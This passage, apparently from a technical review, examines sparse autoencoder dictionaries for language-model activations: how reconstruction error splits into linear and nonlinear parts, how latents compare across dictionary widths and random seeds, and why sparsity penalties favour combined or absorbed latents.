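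The second test is more demanding because it predicts the whole error vector. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B so that Bx is as close as possible to the error x − x̂. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, and the concept's direction is perpendicular to everything the SAE has learned, then B can copy the activation's component along that direction and predict this part of the error exactly. The R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it was lower for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents. B did more than correct a tendency to reconstruct activations at too small a scale. If that were all it did, the cosine similarity between its predictions and the activations would have been near 1, but it was about 0.5.

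### Linear and nonlinear error

This matrix splits the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

Engels and colleagues measured the linear and nonlinear parts of the error in SAEs of different widths with roughly equal L0. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which have the most published SAEs, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The SAEs at layer 20 ranged from about 16,000 to about a million latents. In four other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but the trend is uncertain because few SAEs were available there.

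Engels and colleagues also found that they could predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a constant that was the same for every token. The predictions were good overall but became less accurate as the difference in width grew. Larger and smaller SAEs therefore mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly, so a small SAE, which takes less compute to train, can show which texts a larger one will reconstruct badly. In a sample of 100 tokens, linear error fell with width on each token while nonlinear error hardly changed, as in the averages.

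To explain the split, they propose three sources of error: concepts that have no latent yet, dense structure that no small set of directions can express, and mistakes the SAE makes on concepts it already has, such as giving a latent the wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction. They suggest that linear error comes mostly from the first two sources and nonlinear error mostly from the third. If so, widening the SAE would reduce linear error by adding latents for missing concepts, but the SAE would still make about as many mistakes on the concepts it already has.

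They tested this account on artificial activations made by passing real ones through an SAE, so that every concept in them was a known latent. They removed some latents from the dictionary, then added noise either to the activations (to imitate dense structure) or to the reconstruction (to imitate mistakes). The method separated the two well. Its estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and its estimate of mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction.

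The method did less well in a second simulation, where the activations were sums of random directions, with 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. The researchers simulated an SAE by leaving some of the directions out. They added no noise, so missing concepts were the only source of error and the nonlinear error should have been zero. But the method left some variance unexplained, most of all when the simulated dictionary contained an intermediate share of the directions. The researchers note that random directions imitate language model activations poorly. Still, the result shows that missing concepts can end up in the nonlinear part of the error when their directions overlap with learned ones, and some overlap is unavoidable when concepts outnumber dimensions.

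### Checks on the split

If the linear and nonlinear parts of the error have different sources, they should behave differently. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose error was split about equally between the two parts, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on linear error left about 54%. The linear-error SAE's latents were also about five percentage points easier to explain in an automated test where a language model used a latent's description to predict where it would fire. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are smaller than one would expect if linear error consisted largely of missing concepts and nonlinear error contained hardly any.

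Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error make the language model's predictions worse. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, and slightly more than expected for linear error. This result cannot show where the nonlinear error comes from, because correcting the SAE's mistakes and restoring missing concepts would both improve predictions.

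An SAE's encoder chooses latents in a single step, and it can choose badly even when the dictionary is perfect, as the example of three concepts in a plane showed. Inference-time optimisation keeps the trained dictionary but replaces the encoder with a search. The search adds latents one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error, until it reaches the same number of active latents as the encoder. Engels and colleagues checked the encoder's effect by applying a version called gradient pursuit to the SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed.

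This is evidence against the encoder being the main cause of nonlinear error, and it also fits poorly with the researchers' explanation. If nonlinear error comes mostly from mistakes on known concepts, choosing better latents and strengths should correct many of them. Perhaps the mistakes lie in the decoder directions, which the search cannot change, or the nonlinear part contains more missing concepts than the researchers suggest.

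A dictionary trained with a weak encoder may also adapt to it, so a better encoder may need to be used from the start of training. *Beyond SAEs* reports results for an SAE trained this way on the image model DINOv2, using a matching-pursuit encoder, which also picks latents one at a time. With 32 active latents, it explained 96% of the variance, the same as an ordinary TopK SAE, but had about 352 duplicate latents where the TopK SAE had about three. Only 4% of the variance was left to explain, so rounding would hide an improvement of a few per cent in the error, but not a large one. These figures too suggest that the encoder is a minor part of the problem, at least for this model.

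Other SAEs in the same network did capture some of what the layer 20 SAE missed. Engels and colleagues took published SAEs for several earlier components that feed into the residual stream at layer 20, and could predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 from their outputs. At least that much of the error is therefore structure that a sparse dictionary can represent, even though the layer 20 dictionary did not.

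### Fixed sparsity and training data

The claim that width alone cannot remove nonlinear error is based on SAEs with a constant number of active latents, about 60 in the main comparison. Engels and colleagues extrapolated to SAEs of any width by drawing a horizontal line through the nonlinear error and extending it beyond their largest dictionary. They also fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error. This curve levelled off above the horizontal line, which would mean that some linear error also remains at any width. Both conclusions depend on trends measured over a 64-fold range of widths, and the nonlinear error is clearly flat in only two layers.

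Holding sparsity constant may produce an error that width can't remove. Suppose a token's activation contains 100 concepts and the SAE may use only 60 latents. If each latent stands for one concept, the SAE has to drop 40 concepts, however many latents it has in total. Which ones it drops depends on their relative strengths. No fixed matrix can reproduce that comparison, so much of the loss would appear as nonlinear error. The same tokens would also be hard to reconstruct at every width. OpenAI's results offer a hint of this, since tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues guessed that later activations hold more concepts.

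Raising the number of active latents lowers the error. In Gemma 2, nonlinear error fell as L0 rose. According to OpenAI's formula, an SAE with one million latents and 128 active has a lower error (0.28) than one with 16 million latents and 32 active (0.30). Going from 32 to 128 active latents also lowers the formula's error floor from 0.20 to 0.18. More recent models show the same effect, though its size varies. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports results for SAEs with 8,192 latents on a collection of captioned photographs. Going from 32 to 128 active latents reduced the error from 0.28 to 0.22 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. The same change reduced it by about 31% for one image model and about 10% for the text model F2LLM-4B.

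So part of the error that remains as dictionaries grow is due to the sparsity setting. How much is unclear, because the error floor in OpenAI's formula falls by only 11% when the number of active latents quadruples. Allowing more active latents also makes an SAE harder to interpret, and eventually its descriptions are no longer sparse.

The text used for training matters too. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives when a concept can remain in the error of an SAE that training can no longer improve. One such case is a concept that varies widely while each of the latents is off. The paper also derives a condition that the error of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and checks it on SAEs of several sizes trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The SAEs, including the larger ones, violated the condition on datasets of computer code, which means their errors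 on code contained patterns that a dictionary suited to code would have captured.

The medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 support this. Their error was harder to predict with a linear map than that of Gemma Scope's SAEs. Training on one field had apparently removed some of the linear error without any increase in width, as one would expect if that part contains concepts too rare in general text to get their own latents. The remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear, and so far neither a wider dictionary nor more closely matched training text has eliminated it.

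## Comparing the latents of small and large dictionaries

Error curves show that wider dictionaries leave less out, but not what the additional latents represent. A new latent may represent a concept that the smaller dictionary lacked, or it may be a narrower version of an existing latent. Leask and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by moving latents from one dictionary into another, which they call stitching.

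### Moving latents between dictionaries

The researchers trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, all with an L1 penalty and the same sparsity coefficient. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's predictive accuracy the reconstruction preserves, where replacing every activation with the average activation scores 0%.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Prediction loss recovered |
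|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

The first doubling of width cuts the error by 18%, and the last cuts it by less than 6%. The average number of latents active per token (L0) rises at first and then stays at about 43, so the later gains do not come from using more latents per token.

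Stitching is possible because a reconstruction is a sum of separate contributions. A latent can move to another SAE with its encoder weights and decoder direction intact, and its contribution joins the sum. The procedure for a small and a large SAE is as follows:

1. For each latent in the large SAE, find the latent in the small SAE whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to it (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).
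2. If that similarity is below 0.7, call the large SAE's latent "novel". Otherwise call it a "reconstruction latent".
3. Insert the novel latents into the small SAE one at a time.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the small SAE that it resembles at 0.7 or above. For each group of linked latents, remove the small SAE's members and insert the large SAE's members.
5. Track the error and L0 throughout.

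Reconstruction latents have to be swapped with similar latents in the smaller SAE, because simply adding them would count the same feature twice. For example, the two smallest SAEs each have a latent for the word "with", and the directions of these latents have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If both were active in one SAE, the reconstruction would contain about twice the right amount of "with".

On average, inserting novel latents lowered the error and raised L0, and the swaps that followed lowered both. The researchers repeated the procedure to move in small steps from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. They did the same with two of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but set the threshold at 0.4.

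### How many of the latents are new

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier forum post by two of the researchers, Bussmann and Leask, gives detailed counts for the two smallest SAEs. They individually inserted each latent from the 1,536-latent SAE into the 768-latent SAE and recorded whether the error fell or rose.

| Highest similarity to a latent in the small SAE | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
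|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (novel) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

One of the 657 novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the small SAE respond to words like "suggest" and "note", to words like "surely" and "no doubt", and to words about protection and security, with similarities between 0.30 and 0.35. The small SAE's average error is 2.70 when the "make sure" latent is inactive and 3.29 when it is active. The larger SAE's error also rises on those tokens, from 2.23 to 2.52, so they are harder to reconstruct in general. But the increase in the small SAE is about twice as large, which suggests that it misses some information on those tokens. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across all 657 novel latents.

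Inserting all 657 novel latents together reduced the small SAE's error by almost 10%, to about 2.45. The larger SAE's error is 2.22, so the novel latents account for a little over half of the improvement from doubling the width. The rest comes from replacing the small SAE's latents with their counterparts in the larger one. Reconstruction latents therefore do more than describe the same information with fewer active latents. The fact that 281 of them lowered the error on their own also suggests this, though some of those may be near-duplicates that helped by making up part of the activation strength lost to the L1 penalty.

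Higher L0 also explains part of the gain from novel latents. Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from SAEs of several sizes into "Frankenstein" SAEs and retrained the decoders. One with about 40,000 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But the combined SAEs use many more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. The researchers acknowledge that lowering the sparsity penalty would also have reduced the error.

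The share of latents that are new depends on the definition. By cosine similarity, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) are new. If every latent that lowers the error counts as new, the number is 909 (59%). The study is also known for finding that one-third are new. That figure probably comes from the forum post's summary, which puts the share at about 35%. Bussmann and Leask do not state which pair of SAEs the 35% describes, and it does not match their count for the two smallest SAEs.

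The share also depends on how the SAEs were trained. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports a stitching experiment that inserted latents from SAEs with 65,536 latents into SAEs with 4,096, and counted a latent as novel if it improved the reconstruction. The share of novel latents was 73.8% for BatchTopK SAEs, 52.7% for a kind of Matryoshka SAE, and 33.8% for the paper's own ordered SAE, whose training gives the latents a fixed order. The paper attributes the lower figure to a more complete small dictionary. Ordered training could also make dictionaries of different sizes learn more similar directions, which would lower the share even if the small dictionary missed just as much.

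The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues show both kinds of change at a much larger scale, although only in selected examples. The earthquake latents were new, while the "San Francisco" latent split into two at the middle width and eleven at the largest. GPT-2 small also has a clear case of splitting. In a reply to a comment on their post, Bussmann and Leask report that a single weekday latent at width 768 split into separate latents for individual days at width 49,152. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the day latents' directions.

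### Breaking latents into parts

Besides feature splitting, Leask and colleagues found latents in larger SAEs that closely resembled several latents in a smaller one. For example, a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. To find out how common such combinations are, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. They call its dictionary entries meta-latents.

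The researchers trained the meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs, with one vector per latent instead of one per token. It had 2,304 meta-latents and represented each direction as a sum of about four of them. Because the training set was very small, the researchers went through it 2,000 times.

For example, the latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. The latent for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, activities, Ireland, and words that begin with R. More surprisingly, the latent for the Android operating system includes Californian cities as well as mobile phones and operating systems.

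The researchers then tested how well meta-latents describe the latent they make up. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. The same model then read the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and chose which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that meta-latents are related to their latent, but the other four options were random latents, so a general idea of the subject was often enough to choose correctly. For example, "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" would distinguish an Einstein latent from four unrelated ones, but they fit Max Planck equally well.

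The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed its data only slightly less well. The directions that a small SAE learns from activations can therefore also be combined to approximate the latents of a large SAE. If many of a large SAE's latents are combinations of general concepts, then making the SAE larger has replaced some general latents with specific combinations of them.

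However, related concepts may share components without being combinations of them. Templeton and colleagues found that nearby directions in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries generally have related meanings. If a model has a separate concept for Einstein and gives it a direction close to those of other scientists, a meta-SAE would still find a "scientist" component in it, because that component helps reconstruct many directions. The decomposition describes the dictionary's geometry and can't show whether the model builds "Einstein" out of parts.

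The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than expected by chance. For a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random vectors would explain only about 5%. But that still leaves 45% unexplained. Some of it may be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists with ties to Germany, in which case the latent contains something that the general parts lack. Some may be noise in the learned directions, and some may be parts that a larger meta-SAE would have found. The 55% is also an average, so some latents may break down almost completely and others hardly at all. The experiment therefore supports the claim that many latents in large SAEs are not atomic, but it does not show that they are only combinations.

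### Dictionaries of the same size also differ

Stitching attributes the differences between two dictionaries to their widths, which assumes that two SAEs of the same width would learn the same latents. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) lists stitching among the techniques that depend on such stability. Training starts from random weights set by a seed, and different seeds can lead to different dictionaries. Some "novel" latents might therefore be missing from the small SAE because of its seed rather than its width.

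Leask and colleagues checked this by comparing SAEs of equal width, and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold. If the other 6% had no counterpart because of the seed, then the seed would account for about 90 of the 1,536 latents, far fewer than the 657 they called novel. But other studies have found much less agreement between seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

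*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of SAEs: 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, the paper counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's.

| Study | Model | SAEs | Latents with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | L1, equal widths | 94% |
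| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 latents | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 latents | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 latents | 30% |

Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule explains part of the spread, and the type of SAE explains more. They found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed better across seeds than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. They called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. With about 60 active latents per token, only 0.3% of an L1 SAE's latents were unstable, compared with about 10% of a TopK SAE's. But the L1 SAE's reconstruction was worse, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

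The effect of the seed was therefore probably small in the original GPT-2 stitching experiment, which used L1 SAEs. The 73.8% result for BatchTopK SAEs is less certain, because Gerasimov and colleagues found them about as unstable as TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose report that Google's team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so the two dictionaries in the Gemma Scope check may be more alike than if they had been trained independently.

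In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, wider SAEs also shared a smaller proportion of their latents across seeds. This counts against the 2023 conjecture that dictionaries should settle on the same set of latents as they grow. Training for longer increased agreement, but when Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at around 8%.

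A dictionary can thus lack a concept even when it is large enough to include it. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might conclude that 32,768 latents were too few to include the country-name concept, even though an SAE of the same size with a different seed included it.

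### What unstable latents contain

Song and colleagues are more optimistic about stability. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80 after one-to-one matching, and TopK did better than L1, the reverse of what the other two studies found. They chose the most consistent settings for each type of SAE, and their L1 SAE had many rarely active latents that lowered its average. The ranking of SAE types may therefore depend on tuning and on how a study treats rarely active latents.

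Rare latents were less stable in all three studies. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, latents that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. This complicates any comparison across widths, because the latents a larger dictionary adds are often for rare concepts, and those latents are the most likely to change with the seed.

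Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents also matter less to the reconstruction. Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned surface details more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable latents.

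An unstable latent may reflect a different way of dividing a region that other runs also cover, rather than a concept that they miss. Together, the unstable latents of one SAE covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, and this region had fewer effective dimensions than the region the stable latents covered. To test whether runs could divide the same region differently, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 known directions. Eighty pointed anywhere in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

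In such a case, an SAE can keep the information in the plane without a latent for each of the 20 concepts. Inserting a latent from another run and measuring the error helps distinguish this from a real gap, because a latent that only redescribes what the SAE already reconstructs should not reduce the error much. In the GPT-2 experiment, the error fell for 628 of the 657 novel latents, which suggests that most of them added something. But a latent from a second SAE of the same width might also lower the error, so the size of the improvement should be compared with that same-width control. A stricter test would train several SAEs at each width and count a latent as new only if it appears in most of the wide ones and none of the narrow ones.

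### When two latents count as the same

Almost all of these counts use a cosine similarity threshold, usually 0.7. Bussmann and Leask called their choice somewhat arbitrary. They picked it because it was close to the point where inserting a latent switched from lowering the error to raising it. The threshold is also fairly loose, because when two directions have a similarity of 0.7, projecting one onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length.

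Some evidence suggests that the threshold separates latents with different meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs of latents with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. These figures are for Pythia-160M, and similarities may run lower in other models. Still, they cast doubt on the 0.4 threshold for Gemma Scope, which would count many pairs in the lower range as the same.

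Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, argue that the choice of measure matters as well as the threshold. They compare three kinds of similarity:

- Decoder similarity compares the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction.
- Activation similarity compares the tokens on which they fire, and how strongly.
- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed.

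They prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even for SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire on the same token, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions. In practice the two measures often agree. For the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues found a strong relationship between them (R² of 0.87) for pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5. But the measures should disagree in cases of feature splitting.

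Suvorikova and colleagues work this out for an idealised split, in which each narrow latent keeps the broad latent's direction and takes over some of its tokens. The decoder similarity between the broad latent and each narrow one is then 1, and their activation similarity is the square root of the narrow latent's share of the broad latent's energy (its average squared activation). If the "San Francisco" latent had split this way into eleven equal parts, each would have an activation similarity of √(1/11), or about 0.30, to the original. With a threshold of 0.7, all eleven would be reconstruction latents by decoder similarity but novel latents by activation similarity.

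Their alternative replaces the yes-or-no decision with fractions. Each latent gets a weight proportional to its energy, and an algorithm distributes that weight over the latents of the other dictionary so that as much as possible goes to similar ones. For example, in two SAEs trained on a very small language model, 99% of the weight of one latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" went to a single latent in the other SAE. This made up only 55% of the second latent's weight, so the second latent also covered other things. The same method can represent absorption, where part of a general latent's weight moves to the specific latent that has taken over some of its cases.

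When the method is applied to SAEs that differ only in their seed, much of the disagreement is again in weakly active latents. Across three language models and two widths, the latents holding the last 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the total mismatch, while those holding the top half accounted for 16–29%. The results also changed with the subject of the text, even for the same dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues compared only SAEs of equal width, so their experiments do not provide a graded version of the count of 657.

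## Why the sparsity objective favours combined latents

Wide dictionaries contain latents for combinations such as "blue square". Such a latent may exist because the language model represents the combination as its own concept, or only because the latent lowers the SAE's loss. A short calculation shows when the loss alone should produce a combined latent.

### Coloured shapes

In the example of three colours and three shapes that Leask and colleagues used, suppose the six directions are perpendicular and each concept has strength 1 when present. A blue square is then the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its own length is √2, or about 1.41. Two dictionaries reconstruct all nine objects exactly:

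| Dictionary | Latents | Active per object (L0) | Sum of latent values (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour and per shape | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

The sparsity term is lower with the nine combined latents whether it counts active latents or sums their values. The difference grows with the number of attributes. If the objects also came in three sizes, the L1 penalty per object would be 3 with nine separate latents and √3, or about 1.73, with 27 combined ones.

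An SAE can make this saving only if it has spare latents. With only six, it could give at most six of the nine combinations their own latent, and no mixture of those six would produce the other three. For example, adding "blue square" to "red circle" provides the red and the square needed for a red square, but it also adds blue and circle, and latents cannot take negative values to remove them. With ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE would need 100 combined latents instead of 20 separate ones.

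### A general concept and its special case

The saving needs no extra width when one concept implies another. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, uses dogs and labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so the "labrador" direction never appears in an activation without the "dog" direction. With perpendicular directions and strengths of 1 again, two dictionaries of two latents each reconstruct everything exactly:

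| Text mentions | Separate latents | L1 cost | Absorbing latents | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog | dog = 1 | 1 | dog = 1 | 1 |
| A labrador | dog = 1, labrador = 1 | 2 | labrador = 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the labrador latent points halfway between the two original directions, so it also supplies the "dog" part and the dog latent stays off for labradors. This is called feature absorption. A standard encoder can produce it by giving the dog latent a weight of +1 on the dog direction and −1 on the labrador direction, so that the latent's activation is 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors.

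With only one latent active at a time, blue and square need three latents because they occur in three patterns: blue alone, square alone, and both together. Dog and labrador need only two because they occur in only two patterns.

Under an L1 penalty, training can also reach absorption gradually. If the labrador latent supplies a fraction t of the dog component, a labrador costs

(1 − t) + √(1 + t²)

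which falls steadily from 2 at t = 0 to 1.62 at t = 0.5 and 1.41 at t = 1. Each small step lowers the loss. A penalty on the number of active latents offers no such slope, because two latents stay active until t reaches 1.

Dorrell traces the argument about combinations to Demian Till and the one about absorption to David Chanin and colleagues, both in 2024.

### One more latent: a worked illustration

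An SAE with one spare latent could use it for a concept that has no latent, or for a combination of two concepts that already have one each. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They assume an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 and perpendicular concepts of strength 1, and they ignore the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

- A latent for a missing concept removes a squared error of 1 whenever the concept is present and adds a penalty of 0.1. The net saving is 0.9 times the concept's frequency.
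- A latent for a combination leaves the error unchanged and cuts the penalty from 0.2 to 0.141. The saving is about 0.059 times the combination's frequency.

The objective therefore favours a combined latent if the combination is more than about 15 times as frequent as the missing concept. Including shrinkage raises this threshold to about 16. The threshold depends heavily on the penalty, falling from about 170 when λ is 0.01 to 4 when λ is 0.3. If the penalty counts active latents instead of summing their values, the combined latent reduces it by the full 0.1, and the threshold drops to nine.

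By this comparison, wider SAEs should gain both new concepts and combinations, because the concepts that still lack a latent become rarer as the dictionary grows, while the frequency of any given combination stays the same. Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet that an SAE with N live latents represents concepts down to a frequency of about once in N tokens. Take two unrelated concepts that are each present on 1% of tokens, and so occur together once in 10,000. By that rule, in an SAE with 10,000 latents, a combination would have to appear about once in 650 tokens to be a better use of a latent than the next missing concept, so this pair is too rare. With a million latents, the threshold is once in 65,000, and the pair is common enough. The pair and the next missing concept are equally good uses of a latent at roughly 150,000 latents. Above that size, the SAE should add this pair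 and many other pairs of common concepts before it adds the rarer concepts.

The new latent also changes when the old ones fire. Once "blue square" has its own latent, the code with the lowest loss for a blue square leaves the "blue" and "square" latents off. The general latents therefore stop firing on some examples of their concepts well before the dictionary has enough combined latents to replace them.

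### A fixed cap on active latents

TopK SAEs cap the number of latents active on each token instead of applying a sparsity penalty. Combining two concepts into one latent therefore helps only when a token contains more concepts than the cap allows, because it leaves room for a concept that the SAE would otherwise drop.

Assume again that all concepts have strength 1. On an uncrowded token, a latent for a missing concept reduces the error by 1, and a combined latent doesn't reduce it. On a crowded token, the combined latent reduces the error by 1, and the latent for the missing concept doesn't help because it would only displace an equally strong concept. If 10% of tokens are crowded, a combination must be more than nine times as frequent as a missing concept for the spare latent to reduce more error by representing it. If half are crowded, the two reduce error equally when they are equally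 frequent. A tight cap can therefore favour combinations more strongly than a moderate penalty does, while a generous cap removes most of the incentive to learn them.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found a case that fits the idea that the sparsity objective favours combined latents. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the outputs of two text-embedding models, allowing 32 active latents in the narrowest and 128 in the widest. As width grew, the best match for the prefix "a" got worse at first, then recovered in the largest dictionaries. When they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from setting the number of active latents too low.

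### Conditions for an optimal dictionary

The examples above compare a few dictionaries chosen by hand. Dorrell asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the L1 loss, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The analysis gives each activation the best possible latent values instead of those an encoder computes, then uses the fact that no small change can lower the loss at an optimum.

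For two latents, the resulting condition uses activities rescaled so that each latent has an average of 0 and an "off" value of −1. The negative of the cosine similarity between their decoder directions must lie within the range of rescaled values that the second latent takes while the first is off.

Two independent, sparse concepts satisfy the condition whatever the angle between their directions, because each is sometimes on and sometimes off while the other is off. "Dog" and "labrador" satisfy it only if their cosine similarity is 1, because "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, which leaves −1 as the only recorded value. Separate latents for a general concept and its special case are therefore never optimal unless they point in the same direction. Giving every breed its own latent satisfies the condition because these latents never fire together. Absorption also satisfies it, and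 Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with one category for "not one of the others".

A related effect occurs when a concept has no latent of its own. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal dog latent includes some of the labrador direction, which is a form of feature hedging. For example, suppose a fifth of dogs are labradors and the dog latent always takes the same value. Pointing it exactly along "dog" leaves an average squared error of 0.20 on dog tokens. Adding 0.2 of the labrador direction lowers this to 0.16, but makes the latent slightly wrong for every dog.

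Dorrell checked the first condition on an L1 SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text like the training data, none of the roughly 14 million pairs formed by about 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was. So training seems to remove pairs in which one latent is always active when the other is, at least in this SAE. But the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell only partially checked larger groups of latents.

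Dorrell also derives a test for whether one more latent would lower the loss. If the loss is squared error plus λ times the sum of latent values, another latent helps when any activation has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2. Shrinkage leaves an error of exactly λ/2 when a single latent matches the activation's direction, but √2 times that when two perpendicular latents are active, so adding a combined latent would lower the loss. More latents keep helping until every direction in which activations lie, measured from the SAE's constant vector, has its own latent. An L1 SAE of unlimited width would therefore have one latent for each distinct direction in the data, and its only general latents would be for concepts that occur alone. This is close to the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023.

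### A theory in which general concepts survive

Peng and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K concepts, and that these concepts vary in strength independently of one another. Their SAE can have at most K active latents and has no L1 penalty.

The case for combined latents is weaker when concepts vary independently in strength. If blue has strength 2 and square has strength 1, a latent that points equally towards both leaves a squared error of at least 0.5. With only one latent active, representing every ratio of blue to square would take a separate latent for each ratio. One latent for blue and one for square can represent them all, and a cap of K active latents leaves room for both. The extra combined latents would still reduce an L1 penalty, so the two theories do not contradict each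 other.

Their main theorem concerns SAEs that are too small to include every concept. Let T(m) be the combined frequency of all concepts after the m-th most common. An SAE with m latents whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible must recover every concept whose frequency exceeds a constant times T(m). The theorem requires that, for any two concepts, each sometimes appears without the other. A second theorem allows families of one parent and two children, where a child always implies its parent. If the SAE is large enough for the family's frequency to exceed a similar threshold, the theorem guarantees latents that fire at nearly the same times as the parent and as each child.

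That second theorem appears to conflict with the dog and labrador arithmetic. The results differ because Peng and colleagues let a child's strength exceed its parent's. An absorbing labrador latent adds a fixed amount of "dog" for each unit of "labrador". If "labrador" is much stronger than "dog" on some token, the latent adds too much "dog", and no other latent can subtract it. If "labrador" is weaker, the dog latent still has to add the remainder, so both latents are active and absorption doesn't reduce the number that count towards the cap.

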